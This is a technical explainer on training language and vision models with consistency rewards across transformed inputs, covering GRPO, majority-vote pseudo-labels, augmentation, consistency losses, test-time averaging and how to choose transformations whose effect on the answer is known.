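# Training rewards from consistency under input transformations in language and vision models

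## What a consistency reward is

A consistency reward is a training signal based on how well a machine-learning model's outputs on related inputs fit together. Computing it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Researchers use such rewards mainly to train language models, which read and write text, and vision-language models, which also take images. The rewards are attractive because answer keys are expensive, and Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that even human experts may not have answers to the hardest problems.

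Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give a word problem and a rewording of it in *Co-rewarding*. In the original, Sam takes a 20-day job, earns $60 for each day he works, loses $30 for each day he does not, and ends with $660. How many days did he not work? In the rewording, a contractor has a 20-day job, earns $60 for each day on schedule, pays a $30 fine for each day of delay, and also ends with $660. How many days of delay were there? If n is the number of days not worked or delayed, both problems give 60(20 − n) − 30n = 660, so n = 6.

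Suppose a model answers both versions. If it answers 6 both times, it receives a reward of 1. If it answers 6 for Sam and 14 for the contractor, it receives 0. Fourteen is an easy mistake because it is the number of days on which work went as planned. A program can compute this reward by comparing the two answers, so nobody has to solve the problem first, although someone has to know that the two texts share an answer. A model that answers 14 both times also receives 1, even though 14 is wrong.

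### From a reward to a change in the model

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a *policy*, a probability distribution π(y | x) over outputs y given an input x. A language model samples each token (a word or a piece of one) from a distribution that depends on the input and the tokens so far, so the same question can produce different answers. A *rollout* is one complete output, including the reasoning and the final answer. The *reward* is a number assigned to a rollout. When there is an answer key, training usually uses a ground-truth reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it does not. Without a key, training can instead use a *pseudo-label*, an answer that a model produced and that is treated as correct.

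Training then makes rollouts with above-average reward more probable and those with below-average reward less probable. The update follows the average of A(y) ∇ log π(y | x), where the *advantage* A(y) is the reward of rollout y minus the average reward on the same input. The reward affects the model's weights only through A, so a wrong pseudo-label affects them just as strongly as a right one.

Most of the work on consistency rewards for language models computes the advantage with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard, PPO, trains a second network of about the policy's size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of G rollouts for one question and compares them with each other:

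A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose four of five rollouts on Sam's problem end in 6 and one ends in 14, and the pseudo-label is 6. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. Each rollout that ends in 6 gets an advantage of (1 − 0.8)/0.4 = 0.5, and the one that ends in 14 gets (0 − 0.8)/0.4 = −2. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. If all five rollouts agree, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to the update. If four rollouts end in 14 and only one ends in the correct answer, 6, the pseudo-label is 14 and the correct rollout gets the advantage of −2.

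Two brakes limit how far the policy moves. GRPO clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, so that a single update gains nothing by pushing it outside a narrow band around 1. The other brake is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The full objective is to maximise

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence token by token as ρ − log ρ − 1, with ρ = π_ref/π. The estimate is zero when the two models give a token the same probability. It is about 0.19 when the policy has doubled the probability and about 1.4 when it has raised it tenfold. The setting there was β = 0.04, with 64 rollouts per question; Shafayat and colleagues, training without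 labels, used 0.001. The penalty matters more in label-free training than elsewhere. An answer key stays put while the policy changes, but pseudo-labels drawn from the current policy change with it, which leaves the reference model as the one fixed point in the set-up.

### Invariance and equivariance

Write f(x) for the model's answer to input x, and g for a transformation of the input, such as rewording a question or flipping a picture. Both x and g(x) are *views* of the same input. The model is *invariant* under g when the answer stays the same:

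f(g(x)) = f(x)

The example of Sam and the contractor uses text. With images, a model should count the same number of dogs in a photograph and in its left-to-right mirror image.

The model is *equivariant* under g when the answer changes in a known way g′:

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))

In text, if options B and D of a multiple-choice question are swapped, a model that chose B should now choose D. For images, Venkatraman, Thawkar and colleagues (2026), in *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models*, have a model draw a box around an object, transform the image, and ask for the box again. Their coordinates run from 0 to 1000, so a box that spans 100 to 300 horizontally in the original should span 700 to 900 in the mirror image, at the same vertical position. The reward grows with the overlap between the box expected from the transformation and the one the model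 draws, so a slightly misplaced box still earns some reward.

Whether an answer should be invariant or equivariant depends on both the transformation and the question. When an image is mirrored, a count should stay the same (invariance), but a location should be mirrored too (equivariance). A language model samples its answers, so f(x) is a distribution. In practice, a reward compares sampled final answers, which gives only an estimate of how close the answer distributions are for the original and transformed inputs.

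### One function for many kinds of consistency

Ordinary training scores one input and one output at a time. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this misses a class of faults. Suppose one user asks a model to confirm that the flavouring MSG is harmful, another asks it to confirm that MSG is safe, and the model agrees with both. Each reply can look acceptable by itself, so the fault, known as sycophancy, shows only when someone reads the two together.

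Their remedy is a function φ that scores a group of inputs and outputs jointly. Let R be a relation among the inputs and S the relation that should then hold among the outputs. They define

φ(x_1, …, x_n, y_1, …, y_n) = 1[R → S] − 1

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The value is −1 in exactly one case, when R holds and S does not. In every other case it is 0. For invariance, R is "x_2 is the transformed copy of x_1" and S is "y_2 equals y_1". For equivariance, S becomes "y_2 equals g′(y_1)". For sycophancy, R is "the same question, with a different opinion from the user" and S is "the same answer in substance".

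R and S need to be chosen carefully. For factual consistency, Pres and colleagues propose that if two statements contradict each other, the model's verdicts on them should contradict each other too. This works when one of the statements is known to be true, as in their case, where the model has just learned it as a fact. It fails when both statements are false. For example, "Rome is the capital of Spain" and "Paris is the capital of Spain" contradict each other, but φ would be −1 for a model that correctly calls both false. Limiting R to a statement and its exact negation fixes the problem.

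An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so unrelated inputs score 0 whatever the model does. The practical work is therefore to build groups of inputs for which R holds by construction. When R holds, φ equals the matching reward from the word problem minus 1, and GRPO removes the 1 when it subtracts the group mean. Checking S can be as simple as comparing two strings. For longer answers, Pres and colleagues suggest using another language model as the judge, which introduces that model's mistakes.

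The same φ can be used in training as a hard constraint, a penalty or a reward. Let L be the model's existing objective, such as the likelihood of its training text. With a hard constraint, training maximises L subject to E[φ] = 0, so that no violation ever occurs. Gradient methods handle this badly because φ jumps between two values, so developers instead enforce the constraint when the model generates text, by discarding outputs that violate it, which leaves the weights unchanged. With a penalty, training maximises L + λE[φ], which allows some violations if they raise L enough. With a reward, a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as GRPO trains the model on r = φ.

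The penalty and the reward are equivalent when L is the negative KL divergence from a reference model. Dividing L + λE[φ] by λ then gives E[φ] − (1/λ)KL, which is the earlier objective with β = 1/λ, so raising the weight on consistency is the same as loosening the KL penalty. A developer can also train for consistency without reinforcement learning, by sampling groups of answers and fine-tuning on the consistent ones. If the mismatch between outputs is a smooth function of the model's probabilities or activations, the developer can instead minimise it directly as a consistency loss.

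### Three signals that are easy to confuse

Papers on label-free training use "self-consistency" and "self-rewarding" for signals that measure different things.

The most common is agreement among rollouts on one unchanged input. Its standard form is the *majority-vote reward*: sample G rollouts, extract the final answers, take the most frequent answer as the pseudo-label, and give each rollout

r_i = 1 if its answer equals the most frequent answer, and 0 otherwise.

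*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples 64 rollouts per question for the vote and trains on 32 of them. Shafayat and colleagues use 32 for both, exclude rollouts without a readable answer from the vote, and drop a question if none of its rollouts has a readable answer. The reward is crude, but it can work very well. Zuo and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on the AIME 2024 competition questions without their answers, and the model's score on those questions rose from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent.

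Measuring agreement across transformed inputs needs at least two versions of each input. Zhang and colleagues use the original question and a rewording of it. They take the majority answer to each version as the pseudo-label for rollouts on the other.

A reward for the model's confidence in its own tokens can be computed from one rollout on one view of the input. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists several versions. One rewards low average entropy over the rollout, meaning that the next-token distributions concentrate on a few candidates. Another rewards the probability of the whole output. These rewards don't require extracting or comparing answers, so they can be used on text that has no short final answer, but they can also be high for text that contains no answer at all.

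He et al. put voting on one input and voting across rewordings in a single class, "ensemble-based" rewards, separate from token confidence. That suits their study of rewards that come from the model itself, but the difference between the two kinds of voting matters to anyone designing a transformation. Rewording exposes mistakes that depend on wording but not mistakes in the underlying reasoning, as two possible errors on Sam's problem show. A model that misreads "did not work" as "worked" may answer 14 on nearly every rollout and receive the full majority-vote reward. The question in the contractor's version is about delay, so the misreading may well not carry over, and the views would then disagree. A model could instead overlook that an idle day costs Sam his $60 as well as the $30 deduction. It would then divide the missing $540 by 30 and get 18, and it could easily make the same error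 and get 18 again on the contractor's version.

### The central difficulty

A model can be consistent and wrong. Training rewards whatever raises consistency, whether or not accuracy rises with it.

Let p(a) be the probability that the model gives answer a to the original question, and q(a) the probability that it gives a to the rewording. The expected matching reward is the sum of p(a)q(a) over all answers. If the model gives 6 with probability 0.8 and 14 with probability 0.2 on both wordings, the expected reward is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The reward reaches 1 when the model gives a single answer with probability 1 on both wordings, whether or not that answer is correct. Training therefore pushes a model that starts at 80–20 in favour of 6 towards 6, and would push one that starts at 80–20 in favour of 14 towards 14 equally strongly. He et al. reach the same conclusion about rewards based on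 majority voting and token confidence. Such rewards sharpen the preferences a model already has, which helps when its confidence tracks correctness and does damage when it does not.

A vision model's answers may agree even if it doesn't use the image. Venkatraman and colleagues show a picture of a skateboard resting on a metal ledge. Earlier models trained on answer agreement called the ledge a ramp surface. The researchers attribute this error to what usually appears with skateboards in text, and such an association stays the same from one rollout to the next.

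Shafayat and colleagues observe that a policy can get the maximum majority-vote reward with no knowledge at all, by giving the same response to every question, and the same holds for any reward based on invariance. An equivariance reward rules out most constant answers. For example, a fixed box in the left half of a picture is in the wrong place after a mirror flip. A policy that always draws a box around the whole picture still gets the reward, because the flip doesn't move that box.

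## Augmentation, consistency loss, reward or test-time averaging

When rewording a question doesn't change its answer, a developer can use that fact in four ways. The first is to add reworded questions to the training data with their original labels. The second is to train with a consistency loss, which penalises the model for treating two versions of a question differently. The third is to train with a consistency reward for matching answers. The fourth is to combine the model's answers to several versions at test time, without changing the weights.

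| Use | What the developer computes | What it requires | When it is the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | The ordinary loss ℓ(f(g(x)), y) | Labels | Labels exist |
| Consistency loss | D(p(x), p(g(x))) | Differentiable outputs | Inputs have no labels, and the possible answers are few |
| Consistency reward | r = 1 if the answers to x and g(x) match, otherwise 0 | Several sampled outputs per input and a way to compare them | Inputs have no labels, and answers come at the end of long sampled text |
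| Test-time averaging | The mean of p(g_1(x)), …, p(g_K(x)), or the most frequent answer | K queries for every input | The weights cannot change, or queries are few |

Here p(x) is the model's distribution over answers to x, y is the label, and D is a measure of the difference between two distributions, such as the KL divergence. The formulas are for invariance. For equivariance, g′(y) replaces y in the augmentation loss, and the other three methods must undo g′ before comparing or averaging predictions.

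### Transformed training data

With n labelled examples, augmentation minimises

(1/n) Σ_i E_g[ℓ(f(g(x_i)), y_i)]

where E_g averages over random transformations. In practice a training program picks one random transformation per example at each step, so a step costs about the same as before. The gradient of that one copy is correct on average for the full formula, as Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, point out.

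They also prove that the averaging helps when the invariance is true. Their assumption is about the data: an example and its transformed copy, label included, must be equally likely to occur. A photograph of two dogs is about as likely as its mirror image, and both have the label 2. Let f now stand for any number computed from an example X, such as a prediction or a loss, and let f̄(x) = E_g[f(g(x))] be its average over the copies. Since all copies are equally likely, f̄ has the same mean as f. The variances satisfy

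Var f(X) = Var f̄(X) + E_X[Var_g f(g(X))]

The last term is the variation among transformed copies of one example, which averaging removes. Averaging therefore leaves the estimate's bias unchanged and reduces its variance, so its mean squared error can't rise. The proof requires the transformations to form a group, which means that any two combine into another in the set and each can be undone. Mirror flips form a group but paraphrases don't, so for text the theorem suggests this result without guaranteeing it.

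Averaging predictions across views reduces variance more when the model's errors differ more from view to view. If the errors on K views each have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K). At a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten views reduces the variance by only 18 per cent. Adding transformations that change which mistakes the model makes therefore helps more than adding copies of a transformation that barely affects the model.

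Averaging adds bias when the invariance is false. A handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. If training keeps the original labels on rotated digits, and 6s and 9s are equally common, a classifier can do no better than give the two even odds, however much data it has. For data that are only approximately invariant, Chen and colleagues find a trade-off between bias and variance, with the bias depending on how far the transformation moves the data distribution. A slightly wrong transformation may therefore help on a small dataset, where variance is the larger problem, but hurt on a large one.

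### Consistency losses on unlabelled data

When an input has no label, the prediction from one view of it can serve as the training target for another. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) trained one classifier on the words of a web page and another on the words of links pointing to it, and each classifier labelled new pages for the other. Co-rewarding follows the same pattern with two wordings of a question.

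Later methods made their own views by transforming the input. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019), known as UDA, added a KL divergence term to the ordinary loss on labelled examples. This term measured the difference between the model's predictions for an unlabelled input and for its transformed copy. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) used the predicted class of a lightly transformed image as the pseudo-label for a heavily distorted copy, but only if the model's confidence was above a threshold. Both methods also trained on labelled examples, which discouraged the model from putting every input in one class.

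Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, dropped the labelled examples. Their views are differently worded prompts for one task. One prompt may ask whether a sentence is positive or negative, and another whether it is good or bad. The loss is

L = −E_x E_{i,j} Σ_y q̂(y | x, r_i) log p(y | x, r_j)

where r_i and r_j are two randomly chosen prompts, q̂ is the model's distribution over the labels under r_i, and p is the probability it gives under r_j to the words that stand for label y. The gradient passes only through p, so r_i acts as a fixed teacher for that step. Each prompt is sometimes the teacher and sometimes the student.

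Zhou and colleagues applied this cross-prompt loss to T0, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 datasets of task types it had not been trained for. Accuracy, measured on the average of all prompts' predictions, rose on 9 of the 11. The largest gain was on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 64.6 to 75.2 per cent. That gain may be inflated, because they had tuned their training settings on RTE's labelled validation set. They also ran a control in which the model learned, for each prompt, only from its own predictions on that prompt. The control produced 4.7 of the 6.4 points gained on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, and nearly all of the gain on COPA, another such test. WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, gives cleaner evidence that the model learned from agreement across prompts. The control gained nothing there,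 while the cross-prompt loss raised accuracy from 50.3 to 55.4 per cent.

The loss is lowest when the model gives one label to everything, so its value can't show when to stop. Zhou and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. Let P be the share of prompt pairs that agree, averaged over inputs, and let q_y be the share of all predictions that are label y. Chance agreement is then P_e = Σ q_y², and

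κ = (P − P_e)/(1 − P_e)

If a model uses two labels equally often and its answers to different prompts match in 90 per cent of pairs, κ is (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8. If it answers "yes" 99 per cent of the time and 98.5 per cent of pairs match, κ is only about 0.24, because 98.02 per cent would be expected to match by chance. Zhou and colleagues kept the last checkpoint before κ began to fall steadily, and saw such a fall every time a model collapsed.

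The rule failed on WSC, a test of what a pronoun refers to. Accuracy dropped from 69.2 to 58.3 per cent while κ rose from 0.255 to 0.462. A checkpoint from the middle of the same run was better than the original model, but identifying it required labels. On two of the other datasets, κ fell while accuracy rose by about 4 points. Kappa can therefore help detect when a model has begun to give every input the same label, but it is a poor guide to which uncollapsed checkpoint is most accurate.

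### Averaging and voting at test time

Image classifiers have long averaged their predictions over several crops and flips of a test picture. AlexNet (2012), an influential early deep network, used ten. Liao, Zheng and Yang (2022), in *Zero-Label Prompt Selection*, describe combining predictions from different prompts by averaging probabilities, averaging log-probabilities, or taking a majority vote. Using ten prompts takes ten queries per input, so they ran the whole set only once, on unlabelled examples, and then kept the prompt that agreed most often with the combined prediction. On CB, a small test of inference between sentences, the chosen prompt scored 80.4 per cent with the 11-billion-parameter T0, against an average of 70.1 over all prompts.

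Test-time adaptation changes the weights as well. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) makes several transformed copies of a single test image, averages the model's predictions into p̄, and takes a gradient step that lowers the entropy H(p̄) before answering. This entropy splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/K) Σ_k H(p_k) + (1/K) Σ_k KL(p_k ‖ p̄)

The first part is small when the model is confident on each copy, and the second is small when its predictions agree across copies. MEMO therefore trains for confidence as well as consistency, and can make the model more confident in a wrong prediction. It restores the original weights before the next image so that these mistakes don't accumulate.

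Language models more often vote over samples than over views. Self-consistency voting draws several answers to one unchanged question and returns the most common. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, show why this behaves differently from a vote over paraphrases. They study robot policies, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output a movement. Write the action under instruction k as the correct action plus a systematic error b_k and random noise ε_k. The expected squared error of the average action is

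‖(1/K) Σ_k b_k‖² + (1/K²) Σ_k E‖ε_k‖²

Averaging K samples from one instruction shrinks the noise as 1/K but leaves the bias unchanged, because all the b_k are equal. With K paraphrases, the bias becomes the average of K different biases, which can be larger than the bias of the original instruction.

The loss from paraphrasing was much larger for OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter policy whose developers had fine-tuned it on one wording for each of ten tasks. It succeeded in 85.6 per cent of episodes with the training wording and 47.6 per cent with a paraphrase. Li and colleagues then queried three paraphrases at every step and executed the action closest to the others. This raised success to 53.2 per cent, still 32.4 points below the training wording (95 per cent interval 25.6 to 39.2). Drawing four samples from one paraphrase and choosing among them in the same way gave 58.0 per cent, 10.4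 points better than taking the policy's single most likely action. Some of the loss was therefore noise that could be removed, but most of it was bias, which remained. Test-time averaging works best when a model already handles each view about equally well.

### From voting to training

Voting needs many samples each time a model answers a question. TTRL (Test-Time Reinforcement Learning) instead trains the model with the vote as a reward, so that a single sample does better afterward. Zuo and colleagues train separately on each benchmark's questions, without the answers, and then test on the same questions. They make ten training passes over the 500 questions of MATH-500 and 80 over the much smaller AIME 2024 set.

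Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which improved on AIME 2024, also rose from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent accuracy on MATH-500 and from 35.6 to 68.1 per cent on AMC, another set of competition questions. Its accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1-8B gained less, 8.2 points on average over the four benchmarks, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8 per cent to 0 on AIME.

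Training raised accuracy above that of the original model's majority vote, even though that vote supplied the first pseudo-labels. On AMC, the average single-answer accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended more than 20 points above the original majority vote's accuracy. New votes are taken over the model's answers as it improves, so the pseudo-labels improve too. On MATH-500, the learning curve came close to that of a model rewarded with the true answers to the same questions.

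Some of the gain may have little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels. Before training, it scored 25.9 per cent on the easiest level and 36.3 per cent on the middle one, which suggests that something besides difficulty was lowering its scores. Its responses averaged over 2,100 tokens on both levels, with a limit of 3,072. After training, its responses on the easiest level averaged 624 tokens and its accuracy was 71.2 per cent. The model had probably learned, among other things, to finish and state an answer. Accuracy rose by 45.4 points on the easiest level and 16.8 points on the hardest.

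TTRL also improved the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME when most pseudo-labels were wrong. At the start, only 37 per cent of the majority answers were correct, yet 92 per cent of individual rewards matched those an answer key would have given. This is because a wrong rollout still correctly gets 0 if it differs from a wrong pseudo-label, and the wrong answers were scattered, with the most common answer making up only 16.6 per cent of outputs.

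The 92 per cent figure overstates the quality of the signal, because GRPO gives rare rewards more weight. If 16.6 per cent of the rollouts in a group receive a reward of 1, each of them has an advantage of about 2.2, while each of the others has about −0.45. When the pseudo-label is wrong, the few mistaken rewards therefore each have about five times the weight of a correct zero. TTRL's results show that learning can succeed despite this. The gains may not last, since He and colleagues found that rewards of this kind first raise accuracy and later lower it, although accuracy did not fall with small training sets like these.

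### Does an explicit consistency term help?

When labels exist, a developer can use augmentation with or without a consistency term. Two studies compared these options directly and reached conflicting conclusions.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, worked on reward models, which score a response to a prompt and often guide the training of other models. A reward model should give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. Write R for the reward model's score, s for the score in the training data and ỹ for a paraphrase of response y. Plain augmentation minimises

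(R(x, y) − s)² + (R(x, ỹ) − s)²

while the consistency version minimises

(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²

with α = 10. Wu and colleagues measured how often each model preferred the better of two responses, before and after 28 kinds of transformation, from paraphrases and typing errors to reformatted code. These are the results on ordinary conversations:

| Training | Accuracy on original inputs | Accuracy on transformed inputs | Drop |
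|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 points |
| Paraphrase augmentation | 93.0% | 80.8% | 12.2 points |
| Consistency term | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 points |

The consistency term reduced the drop in accuracy from original to transformed inputs by 7.4 points compared with standard training. Accuracy on transformed inputs rose by 4.3 points, while accuracy on the originals fell by 3.1. The consistency term also gave the smallest drop on harder conversations, reasoning and safety questions, but on safety its accuracy on transformed inputs was lower than that of standard training. On paraphrases alone, it beat augmentation in two of the four categories and lost in the other two, so most of its advantage came from transformations absent from training. The comparison isn't quite even, because the paraphrase term has a weight of 10 in the consistency formula and 1 in the augmentation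 formula. A heavier weight on ordinary augmentation might have closed some of the gap.

Li and colleagues found no such benefit for the robot policy. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on its own demonstrations, which supply the correct actions, but replaced the instructions with 210 paraphrases. They trained a control model on the same data for the same number of steps, using only the original instructions, and tested both models from 250 matched starting positions. Paraphrasing an instruction still lowered the control's success by 32.0 points (interval 25.2 to 38.8), while the change for the augmented model was +2.0 points (−4.0 to +8.0), so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement. The augmented model also succeeded 83.6 per cent of the time on phrasings kept out of training.

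They then added a symmetric KL term, which sums the divergence in both directions between the action distributions under the original and the paraphrased instruction. Compared with augmentation alone, success changed by −2.0 points on paraphrases (−7.2 to +3.2) and by −2.4 on the withheld phrasings (−8.0 to +3.2). These intervals are compatible with a gain of at most about 3 points. Augmentation had already brought success on paraphrases level with success on the original wording, so there was little left to gain. Wu and colleagues' reward model still had a large drop after augmentation, which may be why the explicit term helped there. The practical order is to try augmentation first, measure the remaining inconsistency on transformations left out of training, and add a consistency term only if a gap remains.

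A policy could also become robust to paraphrases by ignoring the instruction. To check this, Li and colleagues gave the robot the instruction for a different task in the same scene but still scored it on the original task, which a policy that follows its instructions should fail. The original OpenVLA succeeded in 2.4 per cent of these episodes, the augmented one in 2.8 per cent and the one with the consistency term in 4.8 per cent, so all three were still using the instruction. A stronger policy, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded 96.4 per cent of the time with the wrong instruction on tasks where the scene revealed the goal. Its robustness to paraphrases on those tasks is therefore almost no evidence that it understands language.

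### When a reward is needed

Most of these alternatives depend on labels or on a short list of possible answers. Zhou and colleagues could compute their loss because their model assigns a probability to each of a few labels. A model that reasons before it answers has no such list. Its probability of answering 6 to the word problem is the sum of the probabilities of every possible chain of reasoning that ends in 6, which no program can compute in full. A program can only sample some chains and compare their answers. Each comparison gives 0 or 1, and derivatives cannot pass back through the sampling step to the weights.

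Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because its update, the average of A(y) ∇ log π(y | x), differentiates only the log-probability of text the model has already produced. The reward can therefore come from any program, such as one that compares two answers or measures the overlap between two boxes. A pseudo-label depends on the weights, so training treats it as a constant during each update, much as Zhou and colleagues block the gradient through the teacher prompt.

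A consistency reward requires several rollouts on every view and a reliable way to compare them. He et al. note that mathematics suits such rewards because final answers are easy to extract, while many general tasks have no clear rule for what counts as the same answer. If an answer key exists, a ground-truth reward on transformed questions is better because it teaches the invariance without rewarding shared mistakes. A consistency reward is for inputs that have no key and whose answers appear only at the end of sampled text.

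## Choosing transformations whose effect on the answer is known

Every consistency reward assumes a relation between the correct answers to two views, and training goes wrong where that relation doesn't hold. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) distinguish two kinds of change to an input. A *nuisance* change leaves the correct answer, as a careful person would give it, the same, while a *semantic* change alters it. Mirroring a photograph is a nuisance change if the task is to count objects, but a semantic change if the task is to locate them. An invariance reward requires nuisance changes, but an equivariance reward can also use a semantic change if a program can work out the new answer from the old one.

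### A catalogue for text and images

These are common transformations of text, each with a case that breaks the assumption:

| Transformation | What the answer should do | Where this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Stay the same | A paraphrase of Sam's problem drops the $30 deduction, so the answer becomes 9 instead of 6 |
| New story background | Stay the same | 35 litres of juice fill 3.5 ten-litre barrels, but 35 pupils need 4 ten-seat minibuses |
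| Reordered answer options | Name the same option by its new letter | One option reads "both A and B" |
| Translation | Keep its meaning | English "billion" becomes Spanish "billón", which is a thousand times larger |
| Negation | Switch between yes and no | "Some of the dogs are brown" and "Some of the dogs are not brown" can both be true |
| New output format | Keep its value | The new format requires a whole number, and the answer is 2.5 |

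For images, the relation depends even more on the question:

| Transformation | What the answer should do | Where this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Left-right flip | Stay the same for a count, mirror for a box | The question asks who is on the left, or what a sign says |
| Crop | Stay the same for an object's name, shift and rescale for a box | The crop removes the object |
| Small rotation | Stay the same for a count, rotate for a point | The question asks whether a shelf is level |
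| Blur | Stay the same | The answer is in small print |
| Colour change | Stay the same for counts and shapes | The question asks about the red line in a chart |

After an image is rotated, the upright box around an object is usually not the original box turned by the same angle, so a reward that compares points is safer than one that compares boxes.

Format changes can expose serious faults in reward models. In the mathematics part of the benchmark that Wu and colleagues transformed, every better response put its final answer in a typeset box, while the worse ones all put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy at picking the better response from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent.

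When a transformation doesn't quite preserve the output, a designer can sometimes reward a weaker relation that still holds. For example, putting a response in quotation marks may justify a slightly lower score for style, so Wu and colleagues put both responses in quotation marks and checked only that their ranking stayed the same.

### What a few broken pairs do to the reward

A pair is *broken* if its two views have different correct answers but the model is rewarded for giving the same answer to both. If 5 per cent of pairs are broken, a model that answers every view correctly gives matching answers on the other 95 per cent, so its average reward is 0.95. A model that is just as good except that it ignores the detail the transformation changed always gives matching answers, so it gets a higher average reward of 1.00, even though it is wrong on one view of every broken pair.

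GRPO can push a good model in this direction. For example, a group might contain eight rollouts on the transformed question of a broken pair, with the answer to the original question as the pseudo-label. If seven rollouts give the new, correct answer and one gives the old answer, only the old answer is rewarded, so the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The wrong rollout gets an advantage of about 2.6, and each correct rollout gets about −0.38. Sound pairs may do little to offset this, because a group whose rollouts all agree contributes nothing to the update.

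Collecting more pairs doesn't help if the transformation changes the correct answer in the same share of them. If that share is ε, a model that is always correct scores 1 − ε. A model can score higher only by giving matching answers to some pairs whose correct answers differ, which means getting at least one answer in each of those pairs wrong. A developer who knows ε can therefore judge when to distrust a rising score. If ε is 5 per cent and the model's answers differ on 30 per cent of pairs, most of the differences come from mistakes. Once they differ on only 6 per cent, most of the remaining differences may be correct.

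### Measuring the broken share

To estimate ε, a developer can draw pairs at random and have people answer the two views separately, because someone who sees both together can easily fill in a number missing from the second. If 10 of 200 pairs are broken, the estimate is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2.7 to 9.0 per cent. If none of 300 is broken, the share is probably below 1 per cent. Each transformation needs its own sample, since an average of 5 per cent could come from option reordering that never fails and a paraphraser that fails one time in five.

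The auditors' own mistakes will look like broken pairs. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) asked 40 people to label handwritten digits, and controlled for such mistakes by leaving half of each person's digits unaltered. They also counted an altered digit as changed only if at least 70 per cent of its labellers agreed on the same new label. All the labellers agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so carelessness explains little of the disagreement on altered ones. An audit of text could include pairs of identical questions to check for auditors' mistakes in the same way.

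### Filtering without the policy

The filter that decides which training pairs are sound should be fixed and separate from the policy. If the policy did the filtering and failed to account for the $30 deduction, it would accept a paraphrase that drops the deduction, and training would reinforce the error. It might also reject a sound paraphrase because it answers that version wrongly, which would remove a pair it could have learned from. If training updated the filter as well, the reward could rise simply because the filter accepted only pairs on which the policy's answers already match.

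Simple programs catch many failures, for example by checking that the numbers 20, 60, 30 and 660 all still appear after Sam's problem is reworded, or that a crop still contains the annotated object. To check back-translation and random word deletion, Wu and colleagues used a separate sentence encoder, a model that turns text into vectors. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the original and the transformed text, and tried again up to ten times if a result fell short. Such a filter removes garbled text but can miss small changes in meaning. For example, deleting "not" from "How many days did he not work?" changes the answer from 6 to 14 but leaves nearly all the words in place.

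A separate language model can compare meanings more closely. Pres and colleagues argue that proposing related inputs and judging whether two responses are consistent are much easier than producing a consistent response from scratch. Tramèr and colleagues prove a limit on how general such a judge can be. If a distance measure always placed inputs with the same correct label closer together than inputs with different labels, copying the label of the nearest labelled example would classify any new input correctly, so building the measure is as hard as solving the task. A filter for one transformation can avoid this difficulty because it only has to check a known edit, such as whether every number is still present.

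Filtering reduces the share of broken pairs but does not eliminate them. If a filter discards 80 per cent of broken pairs and 10 per cent of sound ones, it lowers the broken share from 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. A second audit of the pairs that pass shows whether the filter performs that well.

### Too much invariance

A model that gives the same output when the correct answer has changed is too invariant. Jacobsen and colleagues showed this in an image classifier that they could also run backwards. Only some of the numbers in its last layer determined the class scores. They combined the class scores of one image with the unused numbers of another and ran the network backwards to produce a picture that looked like the second image. The classifier gave this picture exactly the same probabilities over 1,000 classes as the first image. They found the same failure in ResNet-152, a standard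 classifier.

They traced the problem to cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. A network can reach a low loss by using a few features that predict the label well, and nothing in the loss pushes it to use the others. Ordinary labelled training can therefore produce too much invariance even without a consistency reward.

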